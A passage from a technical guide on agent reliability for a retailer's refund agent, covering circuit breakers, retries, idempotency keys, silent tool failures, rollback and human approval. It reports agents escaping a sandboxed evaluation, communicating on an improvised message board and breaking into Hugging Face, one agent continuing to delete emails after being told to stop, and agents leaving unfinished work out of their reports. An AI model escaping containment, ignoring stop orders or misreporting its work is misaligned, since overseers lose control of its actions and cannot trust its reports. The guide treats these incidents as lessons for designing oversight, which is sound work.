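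The effects of switching models can outlast the outage. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied agents that carry their history from one session to the next, using open-weight models on shopping, travel and search tasks. A model that inherited another's history tended to copy its habits. After reading a small model's sessions, a larger one mentioned budgets and verification almost as rarely as the small one had. The larger model's average score was 23.7 with the raw history and 29.9 when the harness replaced that history with summaries, though both were lower than when it had worked alone throughout. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, summaries cut its score from 28.6 to 14.7.

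Both studies suggest that the harness should pass on the full record when it switches to a weaker model. They also suggest that, when it switches back, it should give the stronger model a summary, or restart the task if nothing irreversible has happened. If the refund agent restarts the task, it must still receive the list of payments already made.

The retailer also shouldn't automatically give a substitute model the same powers. Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the exact model version, logging it with every decision, and replaying a set of recorded faults whenever the model changes. Before any outage, the retailer could replay a few hundred past refund cases on its backup model, including blocked attempts and cases where customers changed their story. If the backup stays within the rules in those cases, it can take over with approval required. If the retailer has never tested it, the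 backup should do no more than write drafts. AWS also advises tracking how often the fallback runs, since a backup model that answers a third of all requests has become part of normal operation.

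## Deciding when the agent should step down

The refund agent's five modes are only useful if the harness moves the agent between them at the right time. If the harness steps the agent down too late, the agent pays out money it shouldn't. If it steps the agent down at every brief fault, customers wait for no reason and staff learn to ignore the alarms.

### Triggers that code can enforce

A trigger is a condition that moves the agent to a lower mode or ends its run. The retailer might choose the thresholds below.

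| Trigger | Example | Can code outside the model enforce it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and timeouts | 5 of the last 20 fraud checks failed | Yes | Read-only |
| Spending and step limits | Refunds exceed $20,000 in an hour, or a run exceeds 30 tool calls | Yes | Read-only, or end the run |
| Repeated actions | The agent makes the same call three times in one run | Yes for exact repeats; reworded ones need judgement | End the run and pass it to staff |
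| Policy denials | After a denial, the agent tries a smaller refund on the same order | Yes | Require approval for that order |
| Disagreement with an outside check | The payment provider lists a refund that the log lacks | Yes, if software compares the two | Pause |
| Human alarm | A supervisor notices strange refunds | Code can carry out the stop, but a person has to raise the alarm | Pause |

Suppose refunds reach $12,000 in the busiest normal hour. At the worst-case rate calculated earlier, about $83,000 an hour, the agent would hit the $20,000 limit after 14 minutes.

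A limit can fail if the counter is in the wrong place. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a test of the step limit in CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The model sometimes wrote malformed tool calls, and CrewAI's retries ran out before the step counter reached its limit. None of the ten runs finished. The paper's alternative counts each call to the model's provider, including those whose replies the harness can't parse. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for groups of agents, also counts outside the agent. It warns an agent that has used 85% of its tokens, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it.

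When an agent repeats itself, it is sometimes better to try correcting it before ending the run. In an example from *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), an agent called a tool it didn't have ten times in a row, which used up the run's error allowance. When the harness instead rejected such calls before they ran and told the model to correct them, the agent completed the task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generalises this approach by giving the harness separate budgets for retries, new plans, substitute tools, stronger models, time and money. Once the recovery budget runs out, the harness degrades the service, calls a person or stops.

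People need a way to make the agent step down that doesn't depend on the model obeying them. OpenClaw kept deleting emails after Summer Yue typed an order to stop, so the retailer's stop button should withdraw the agent's credentials and not just send it a message. The harness can also safely grant the model's own request to step down, but it should never let the model move itself back up.

### The three states of a circuit breaker

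For errors and timeouts, the usual trigger is a *circuit breaker*, a component that sits between the harness and one dependency. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* gives it three states:

- *Closed* is the normal state. Calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many, it opens.
- *Open* means that calls fail immediately, without reaching the service. A timer starts, which gives the service time to recover.
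- *Half-open* begins when the timer runs out. The breaker lets a few trial calls through, then closes if they succeed or opens again if they fail.

The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows only through a closed switch. They can be confusing next to "fail closed", because an *open* breaker on the fraud check makes refunds fail closed.

AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* advises letting administrators open or close the breaker by hand, and logging the calls that fail while it is open. For the retailer, each failed call may mean that a customer didn't get her refund. The breaker should also change the agent's mode. If it only returns an error, the model may try another way to finish the task, as the PocketOS agent did after its credential mismatch.

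### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the breaker opens when 5 or more of the last 20 calls have failed. If each call fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a given window of 20 calls trips the breaker is:

`P(trip) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k = 0 to 4`

The sum is the chance of four failures or fewer. The next table compares this threshold with a lower and a higher one.

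| Failures needed in 20 calls | Trips at a normal 5% error rate | Trips at a 20% error rate | Trips at a 40% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 79% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 37% | 95% |
| 8 | Under 0.001% | 3% | 58% |

A threshold of 5 is a good compromise for serious faults, though it often misses a service that fails one call in five. With about 3,000 refunds a day, the agent makes roughly two fraud checks a minute, so 20 calls take about ten minutes. In a total outage, the breaker would open after two or three minutes.

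With a 0.3% chance of a false trip in each window and 150 separate windows a day, the breaker would trip falsely every two or three days. A breaker that recalculates after every call has more chances to trip and would trip falsely more than once a day. If the breaker stays open for one minute, each false trip delays about two refunds, which the retailer can accept.

These figures hold only if failures are independent, and real failures tend to cluster. A service that is completely down 5% of the time and otherwise perfect has the same average error rate as the normal service in the table. But it would trip the breaker in about 5% of windows, nearly 20 times the calculated rate, and those trips would be correct. A service that is completely down 40% of the time would trip it in roughly 40% of windows, rather than the calculated 95%.

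Clusters of failures from a single request do more harm. Suppose one order contains a character that the fraud service can't read, and the agent submits it five times. The breaker then blocks refunds for every customer, even though the service is healthy. To prevent this, the breaker should count at most one failure per run and ignore errors caused by the request.

### How retries multiply

One refund can produce far more than five failures. Suppose the model makes up to three requests for a fraud check, the harness sends each request up to three times, and the software library that contacts the service makes three attempts per send. If the service is down, one refund generates 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. Those calls fill the breaker's whole window, and two refunds a minute send the failing service 54 calls a minute.

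The retailer may not know about all three layers. For example, AWS's developer toolkit makes three attempts by default. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes an already overloaded database that receives 64 attempts from one user action because three layers each try four times.

AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends retrying at only one level. Google adds a limit on total retries, such as 60 a minute for each process, and advises against retrying malformed requests, which will never succeed. The wait between attempts should also grow. *HiveMind* uses this formula for the delay before attempt *k*:

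`d_k = min(d_max, d_base × 2^k + U(0, d_base))`

U is a random amount between zero and the base delay. With a base of one second, the waits are 2 to 3 seconds, then 4 to 5, then 8 to 9, up to a maximum. The random part keeps agents that failed together from retrying at the same moment.

The harness, not the model, should decide when to retry. A payment that timed out is safe to retry if the new request carries the same *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and pay only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the valid key when the input also contains a second one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 10 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time, but a retailer shouldn't let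 duplicate payments depend on the choice of model or the wording of a label.

For services without such keys, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether the action took place and allows a single retry only if it did not.

### Failures that raise no error

A circuit breaker counts errors, so it can't detect a *silent failure*, in which a tool returns plausible but wrong data. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that compares silent failures with obvious errors. Its 400 tasks use simulated tools for jobs such as shopping, travel and finance. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four types of planted fault. Each fault is either an obvious error or corrupted data, and it either clears after the first call or persists.

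The table shows how often, on average, nine models recovered when they were told in the prompt that tools might fail. An agent counted as recovering if it retried successfully, found another route or sensibly gave up on an impossible task.

| Fault | Obvious error | Plausible but corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Clears after the first call | 81% | 28% |
| Persists | 38% | 18% |

The average difference between the columns is 37 percentage points. It is smaller for persistent faults because the models already handled obvious ones poorly.

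Silent faults were even more damaging without the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing was wrong and about 6% when a tool returned corrupted data. The warning raised that 6% to between 25% and 28%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the warning, completing 43% of tasks with temporary silent faults and 34% with persistent ones.

Larger models may not solve the problem of recovering from faults soon. Among six open-weight models tested on ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size came with an 18-point gain in ordinary task success but only a 5-point gain in recovery. ToolMaze plants its faults deliberately, so its results don't measure how often silent failures happen in real use.

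In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) looked for silent failures in 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which software queries a database. Eleven had at least one. In the most common failure, the API ignored a misnamed search filter and returned the count for the whole database, with a status code that means success. One such count was 691 times too large.

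### Checks that catch silent failures

The same study proposes SilentGuard, a set of checks that the harness runs on each tool result. Its main check uses a rule that any correct count must obey:

`N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)`

Suppose the refund agent queries the database for the number of refunds a customer has received in the past year. The harness sends two extra queries, one for her older refunds and one for all her refunds. If the counts are 2, 5 and 7, the first two add up to the third, as they should. If the database ignores the date filter, it returns 7 for every query, and the first two counts add up to 14 instead of 7.

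Dip and colleagues then compared ways to respond to a failed check. They gave agents counting tasks with planted silent faults and measured how often the agents reported a wrong number.

| Harness's response to a failed check | Seven open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 89.4% | 59.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 11.3% | 63.2% |
| Warn, and permit "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 45.1% |
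| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Most of the models reported a number even after the harness warned them that the number had failed a check. Sol usually heeded the warning, but Luna did not. Withholding the number worked for every model and didn't reduce the open-weight models' accuracy when the tools were working.

The drawback is that agents often gave no answer. Under planted faults, the share of correct answers from the open-weight models fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. This is acceptable for refunds, because staff can look up the missing number. A more serious weakness is that some wrong answers still satisfy the equation. On six new types of fault, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The researchers also tried letting the harness repair the count by another route, but it marked 49 wrong repairs on the new faults as verified.

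Before building any of this, the retailer should make its harness reject requests with parameters that the API's documentation doesn't list. The researchers tested this check on nine real APIs after planting a wrong filter name in the instructions. It cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes monitors that learn what normal results look like and attach a warning to unusual ones. This might catch a negative price, but in Dip and colleagues' tests it left 72.2% of answers wrong, because a wrong count usually looks normal. Sending every call twice helps with faults that clear quickly, but it also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, so the retailer should do this only for lookups.

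None of these checks would reliably catch the stale order database described earlier, because old data can be consistent. To detect stale data, the retailer could keep a dummy order, change its note every minute through the warehouse system and check that the agent's lookup tool returns the new note. The breaker should count a failed check as a failed call, so that silent failures can also trigger a change of mode.

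### When one agent in a group degrades

In a group of agents, one agent's mistake becomes another's input. If the chat agent misreads an order number, the refund agent receives a well-formed request for the wrong order. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which planted faults spread further in longer chains of agents, and blind retries repeated the same errors. Liu (2026) reports in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* that data consistency fell to 87% after two steps and 52% after five. These figures are only an illustration, because they come from one company's own system and can't justify the much broader theory Liu uses them to support.

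An agent can also keep replying normally while the quality of its work declines, which engineers call a *gray failure*. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, describe a way for agents to identify such a member without a central controller:

1. A neighbouring agent with the same skills scores each output three times, from 0 to 1, and the middle score counts.
2. If the score is 0.40 or less, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers discuss the output. If they also score it low, the reviewers replace it.
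3. The system measures how far the agent's recent scores fall below its healthy neighbours' on the same kind of task. It averages the last eight gaps and adjusts the result for the normal variation among neighbours.
4. An adjusted gap of 1.2 or more makes the agent *watched*, so two reviewers check everything it produces. Two consecutive results of 2 or more make it *isolated*, and it receives no ordinary work.
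5. After ten tasks, an isolated agent can receive a trial task. One result below 2 moves it back to watched, and a later result below 1.2 returns it to normal.

The researchers tested this on groups of six agents by replacing the models behind two of them with a much weaker one. On mathematics problems, MeshHeal isolated one of the two after an average of 8 tasks and the other after 12. Both stayed isolated until the researchers restored their models, and returned to normal about 45 tasks after that. Across three benchmarks, the degraded groups answered 83.9% of questions correctly using 51,000 tokens per task, compared with 80.7% and 115,000 tokens for the best competing system.

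MeshHeal reduced false alarms by comparing agents with their neighbours. With one pair of models, a fixed score threshold isolated all four healthy agents, while MeshHeal isolated none of them. But the main test was easy, since reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded agents 0.08. MeshHeal also caught a milder decline, though a fault affecting one answer in 20 would be much harder to find.

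Comparing each agent with its neighbours won't reveal a problem if they all get worse together. This is likely for a retailer whose agents all use the same model, since one bad update would affect them all. The retailer should also run a fixed set of past cases through the agents every day and compare the results with last month's.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

A trigger also needs a person or program to act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes several earlier signals in its technical report.

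| Date | What staff or monitoring tools found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the significance of the messages was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
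| 4–5 July | An outage of the internal service that supplied software packages, which agents had compromised | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known security holes |
| 7 July | No new signal | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation that day and linked it to Hugging Face the next |

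The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the on-call staff's advice and within a week of the restart. On 27 June, the responders knew which evaluation was responsible, but they had no rule requiring them to stop it. After the outage, OpenAI repaired the service but restarted the evaluations without addressing the agents' behaviour. It acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

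OpenAI has since changed both its monitoring and its response:

- Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of models in more of its training runs and evaluations. The goal is to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.
- The monitors aim to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
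- OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations across the company, including automatically if nobody answers a page.
- A new protocol will define which behaviour requires escalation, who can pause the work and who can approve its return.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is retrospective, and a page alone might not have helped, because responders also received the alert in June. The 30-minute rule is the more important change because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

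For the refund agent, even 30 minutes is too long to wait, because in the worst case it could pay out about $41,700 in that time. Pausing refunds for half an hour would delay about 63 of them, which costs $375 at the earlier estimate of $6 each. Compared with the worst-case loss, pausing immediately is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 0.9%. The harness should therefore pause refunds first and let staff investigate afterwards.

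### Returning to normal

Some systems, including *HiveMind*'s circuit breaker and the solar telescope described earlier, return to normal after one successful call. This is a weak test, because a service that still fails 40% of the time will pass it 60% of the time. The harness would restore full operation within a minute or two, trip again about six minutes later, and could repeat this cycle for hours.

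| Test for recovery | Passes if 40% of calls still fail | Passes if errors are back to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 60% | 95% |
| Ten successes in a row | 0.6% | 60% |
| At most two failures in 20 calls | 0.4% | 92% |

Requiring ten successes in a row is a strict test, but it rejects a healthy service 40% of the time. Allowing two failures in 20 calls is better on both counts. These figures again assume independent failures, so the harness should spread the test calls over several minutes, for example by making one every 15 seconds for about five minutes.

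The test calls should be fraud checks or lookups with known answers, never payments. The harness must compare the content of each response with the known answer, since a silent failure also returns a success code.

After the test passes, the agent should move up one mode at a time. A two-hour outage leaves about 250 refunds waiting, and releasing them all at once could overload the fraud service again. For a similar reason, Google advises adding load slowly after a restart. If the breaker trips three times in a day for the same service, the harness should stay in the lower mode until an engineer finds the cause.

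Automatic return is suitable only when a dependency failed. If the agent behaved dangerously, or its log disagreed with the payment provider's list, a successful test call does not show whether the cause has been fixed. In those cases, a named person should restore each power separately and record in the log what went wrong and what has changed since.

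## Stopping, undoing and handing over a half-finished task

A switch to a lower mode, a crash, a timeout or a supervisor's stop button can interrupt the agent halfway through a task such as a refund. The harness then has to finish the task, undo it or hand it to a person, and the wrong choice can do more harm than the original fault.

### A refund interrupted after payment

The $140 refund on order 58213 changes three things outside the agent:

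1. The payment service sends the customer $140.
2. The harness marks the order as refunded in the retailer's database.
3. The email service tells the customer.

Suppose the harness crashes after the first step. The customer has her money, but the order record still shows no refund. If the harness restarts the task from the beginning, the agent looks up the order, finds no refund and pays another $140. If this happens with one in a thousand of the retailer's 3,000 daily payments, three customers a day will be paid twice.

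Recording the refund before paying it can cause the opposite error. If the agent crashes between the two steps, the database shows a refund that never happened, and the restarted agent skips the payment. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They interrupted each workflow between the action and the record, then resumed it from its latest checkpoint. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 workflows, and recording first did so in 93, so swapping the two steps doesn't solve the problem. These figures don't show how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers chose the worst possible moment for the interruption.

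An idempotency key does prevent the second payment:

1. Before paying, the harness creates a key for this refund and saves it to permanent storage.
2. It sends the payment request with the key.
3. The payment service pays and stores the key with the result.
4. After the crash, the harness reads the saved key and sends the same request again.
5. The service recognises the key, pays nothing and returns the original reference, 90177.

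The harness can now update the order and send the email. This works only if every attempt uses the same key, so a harness that creates a new key at each restart has no protection against duplicate refunds. But a key made from the order number alone would block a legitimate refund for a second item in the same order. The retailer should also check how long its payment service stores keys, since staff may not resume a task until after the weekend.

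### One approval, several payments

A saved key protects the retailer when the harness repeats a request, but the agent may also ask for the same refund again as if it were new. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. The system issues a token that works once, and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. When the agent asks again, the system issues a second single-use token under the same approval, and another $500 leaves the account.

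To see how often agents repeat requests, the researchers ran three families of models on 282 high-risk actions. They tested each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran each combination three times, for 10,152 runs in total.

| What the agent experienced | Runs in which it repeated the request |
|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |
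| All runs | 39.8% |

Every run contained a planted uncertainty, so the retailer should expect far fewer repeats overall. Rates ranged from 36% to 44% across the three model families, which suggests that changing the model would not solve the problem.

Xu and colleagues propose keeping a permanent record of each approval, with the exact action and how many times the agent may carry it out, which is once for the $140 refund. Before paying, the harness changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" in a single database operation, so if two copies of the agent try at once, only one succeeds. The record also supplies the idempotency key, which a restarted harness reuses. When the payment service returns a receipt, the record changes to "committed" and the approval cannot be used again.

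The researchers killed and restarted the software on 12,000 different schedules. No approval exceeded its limit, and actions were repeated only when the receiving service ignored the key. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records worked equally well, so the retailer can build this into its existing database. The procedure took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

Recognising that two requests are the same is harder, because the agent might ask for "$140.00" the first time and "14,000 cents" the second. Software can convert each request to a standard form before comparing them. In the researchers' tests, writing these conversions separately for each tool cut the share of equivalent requests that went undetected from 13.9% to 0.9%.

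Rewinding the conversation must also leave the approval record intact. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing approvals, and a count of their uses, outside both the conversation and any store the agent can edit. Otherwise, returning the conversation to 14:31 would make an approval the agent had already used look unused.

### Checkpoints, staging and sagas

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a run's state from which the harness can resume. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves one after each step of a workflow. If a crash interrupts a step, LangGraph runs that whole step again, including any tool calls that already succeeded. Developers should therefore give each payment its own step and its own idempotency key.

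*Staging* holds back changes until the whole task has passed its checks. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent edits a separate copy of its files, where it can read its edits as if they had taken effect, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes, software checks the edits and messages together, then applies them all or discards them all. The refund agent's email could wait in an outbox like this until the payment service confirms the refund.

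Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45, checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all of them. The researchers designed many of the risks to be visible only across several steps, which favours a system that checks the whole task.

Cordon also undid failed work more completely than Git. In 15 trials, it took a median of 4 milliseconds and left no stray differences, and the agent could always continue. Two common Git commands typically left 73 stray differences, partly because they ignore untracked files. Adding a clean-up command removed the stray files, but 3 of the 15 tasks still couldn't continue because Git had not restored file permissions.

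After a crash, Cordon's response depends on how far the task had got.

| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, but nothing run | Cancels the task |
| Partly run | Asks a person to review it, because the software can't tell how far the commands got |
| Undergoing its final check | Repeats the check |
| Passed, with changes being applied | Finishes if the files match the saved plan; otherwise rolls back |
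| Message already sent | Does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Some steps have to take effect before the whole task is finished. A travel-booking agent has to reserve the flight before it knows whether the hotel has a room. The database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced the *saga* in 1987 for long tasks of this kind. Each step in a saga takes effect immediately and has a matching compensating action. If a later step fails, software runs the compensating actions in reverse order, such as cancelling the hotel and then the flight.

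*SagaLLM* (2025) points out that saga-based business software usually follows a fixed sequence and adapts poorly to surprises. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write out the whole saga in advance. The retailer can instead attach a compensating action to each tool and have the harness list, as the run proceeds, the ones it would need.

Compensation can't recall a sent email. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) set up 500 cases in which an agent tried to send an email during a task that was going to fail or be cancelled.

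| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restart from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, which holds the email until the task is final | 0 |

In a matching test with 500 valid emails, every method delivered them all. Two other methods that held back emails also sent no invalid ones, so the protection comes from the delay more than from the rest of Atomix's design. It also depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid ones.

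In simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, where 30% of tool calls had faults, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. Restarting from a checkpoint completed 16, while the saga and most other methods completed at most 2. The retailer can therefore expect a similar benefit from checkpoints, as long as it holds its emails separately.

### Putting the irreversible steps last

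The retailer should sort its agent's actions by what it can do if the rest of the task fails.

| Type | Examples | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Edit an order note, save a draft | Restore the old version |
| Compensable | Book a courier, pay a refund | Cancel the courier, ask for the money back |
| Irreversible | Send an email, delete data that has no backup | Limit the damage, for example with a correction |

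The agent should carry out reversible actions first, then compensable ones, then irreversible ones. Refunds are only just compensable, because a customer may refuse to return the money. For the refund, the order is:

1. Look up the order, check for fraud and get approval.
2. Mark the order "refund pending" and save the idempotency key with it.
3. Pay.
4. Mark the order "refunded" and add the payment reference.
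5. Send the email.

The order record now changes both before and after the payment, which resolves the problem in the 96 workflows. If a restarted harness finds "refund pending", it sends the payment request again with the saved key. If it finds "refunded", it only has to send the email. A crash just after it sends the email could still lead to a second copy, but that would do little harm.

If a task has two irreversible steps, the harness should usually start with the one more likely to fail. No order is completely safe because, as Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge, software can't restore the original state if the first step succeeds and the second keeps failing. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which steps took effect.

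When Atomix holds back an email, it reports the message to the model as "queued". A model that treats this as "sent" may tell the customer to check her inbox, so the tool's reply should state that the email has not gone out yet.

### Why rewinding an agent is harder than rewinding a program

An ordinary program often keeps all its state in one database, which an operator can restore to an earlier moment in a single step. An agent's state is spread across its files, conversation, long-term memory and the model server's cache, so a rollback has to restore all four to the same moment.

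Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that fixes a security flaw, runs the tests and notes that they passed. If a rewind then restores the old files but keeps the conversation, the agent has the flawed code and a genuine record of passing tests for the fixed files, which no longer exist. It may then submit the flawed code without testing it.

The researchers compared what five products restore.

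| Product | What a rewind restores | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Files, running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | Files, running programs |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation | Earlier turns, files over 10 MB |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both, as the user chooses | Running programs |
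| E2B | All files and running programs in an isolated environment | Anything stored outside that environment |

The researchers ran 347 tasks on each product and rewound every run to a randomly chosen checkpoint. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the checkpoint lacked something that the rest of the task depended on. With Hermes and Cline, the files and the conversation came from different moments in about 70% of runs. E2B had neither problem. They counted any mismatch that could change the task's outcome, so many of these mismatches would have done no harm.

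Even after a complete rewind, the agent may not do the same thing again. In 68% of the runs, repeating the work after the checkpoint gave a different result that mattered to the task, so an approval for the agent's first plan may not fit its second. Saved text can also change its meaning. The researchers found 1,357 context-dependent phrases in the saved states, and the most common was "now". If the refund agent saves "the return window closes today" on Friday and resumes on Monday, the note will be wrong, so the harness should save the actual date instead of "today".

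The server's cache is the easiest part to forget because it doesn't appear in the conversation. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had seven open-weight models make protected decisions, such as who should receive a confidential file, keeping the text the same and changing only the cache. As mentioned earlier, leftover calculations changed the decision in 25 of 63 cases.

Two of the seven models followed the discarded text in all nine cases, and three never did. Size did not explain the difference, since the two that always did had 3.8 billion and 9 billion parameters, while one with 8 billion never did. In a separate test with five of the models, LangGraph's own rewind function correctly removed the text from the conversation, but the old cache still changed 25 of 45 decisions. Telling the models to distrust rejected content reduced that number only to 14.

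Cutting the cache back to the right length or restoring a saved copy worked as well as rebuilding it. Some widely used servers avoid the problem because they reuse calculations only for text in the new request. The retailer may not be able to check its provider's cache, so after a rewind it should resend the whole remaining conversation in a new session.

### What AgentRewind adds

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point when it gets stuck. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the software saves the conversation and the workspace files together. A rewind then has four steps:

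1. The agent reads a list of checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each one, and chooses where to return.
2. It writes a short note on what it tried and why that failed.
3. The software restores the files and conversation from that moment.
4. It adds the note to the restored conversation, and the agent continues.

The software copies earlier model replies and tool results from its log instead of running the tool calls again, so a payment made before the checkpoint isn't repeated.

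The researchers built a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checks in order. After each attempt, the agent learns only the first requirement it has not met. They ran GPT-5.4 with the full system and with parts of it removed.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
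| Without the note on the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than not rewinding. The agent's changes were still in the files, but the restored conversation no longer showed them, except for what the agent had written in its short note.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, including six that had been deliberately damaged. A wrong setting overwrote those six. An agent that carried on after the mistake could not recreate them exactly. Another restarted 26 times, losing its completed repairs each time, and never met every requirement. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the point before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the task.

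Zhuang and colleagues also tried to rescue 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly. Continuing from the same point rescued 4, and AgentRewind rescued 15. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Their own benchmark contains many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, so it gives rewinding more opportunities to help.

AgentRewind restores only workspace files. It can't reverse a payment, an email or a change in another company's system, and it relies on outside checks to detect that the agent is stuck. The retailer could use it while the agent prepares a refund, but the harness should block any rewind to a point before a payment. After the payment, the agent can only continue by updating the order record and sending the email, or hand the task to a person.

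### What a handover note must contain

A person who takes over needs to know which steps took effect. The harness should fill in those facts from the log and the payment service, because agents' own reports often leave out unfinished work. For the interrupted refund, the note might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Refund of $140 on order 58213, damaged item |
| Done | Paid at 14:32; payment reference 90177 |
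| Not done | Order record and email to the customer |
| Uncertain | Nothing; the payment service has confirmed the refund |
| Decision needed | Finish the refund, or investigate first |
| Deadline | 15:00, when the harness will finish the last two steps |
| Agent's remaining powers | Read-only; the harness has withdrawn its payment credential |

If the payment had timed out, the "uncertain" row would be the most important. A supervisor who doesn't know that a payment may already have gone through could make a second one by hand. The note should therefore include the idempotency key, and the supervisor's payment screen should use it.

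### How long to wait, and what to do if nobody answers

The task should determine how long the agent waits. Vyas and colleagues make this point about process plants, where a slow batch process can allow tens of seconds for a decision but a fast control loop can't wait for a language model. A customer can wait longer for a refund, but the permissions behind it expire. In the example, the chat agent's authority for the $140 payment runs out at 14:43, so if the refund agent asks for approval at 14:30, it can wait at most 13 minutes.

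The harness could alert one supervisor at 14:30 and a second at 14:35. If neither has answered by 14:43, the harness should choose its next step based on where the task stopped.

| Where the task stopped | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Before payment | Cancel the request, put the case in the staff queue and tell the customer |
| During payment, result unknown | Ask the payment service again with the same key, and block other refunds on the order |
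| After a confirmed payment | Update the order and send a standard email |

The harness should never treat silence as approval. It also shouldn't leave a correct payment unrecorded because a supervisor is away, so the last row lets it finish. If the payment itself looks wrong, the harness should stop and keep alerting staff.

Approvals should also expire. Chen and colleagues limit each approval to one action, one recipient and one time period. If a supervisor clicks "approve" at 15:10, the harness should check the order again and ask for a new approval, since a colleague may have paid the customer by phone in the meantime.

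### Whether human review catches errors

People who receive many requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. The retailer's three supervisors handle 300 approvals a day between them. At two minutes each, that is 3 hours and 20 minutes of checking per person, so they are strongly tempted to click without reading.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that this is happening, and it is a poor measure of how many errors supervisors catch. Suppose 15 of the 300 requests are wrong, and supervisors approve 97% of the 300 and refuse the other nine. They caught 60% of the errors if all nine refusals were correct, but only about 3% if they refused at random. The retailer can estimate the actual share by adding requests it knows are wrong, with the payment blocked, and counting how many the supervisors refuse.

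Human readers caught 37% of the falsified agent records in the test described earlier, just below the break-even rate for approval in the stale-data example. A supervisor checking one refund has an easier job than someone reading a long coding record, but the retailer still shouldn't assume a catch rate of 80% without measuring it.

Published tests of approval systems often don't show whether a person would notice a mistake. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran Cordon with fixed policies of approving, rejecting or mixing the two. Approving everything added an average of 5.8 seconds to a 25.6-second task, but a policy that always approves can't test whether a person would catch an error.

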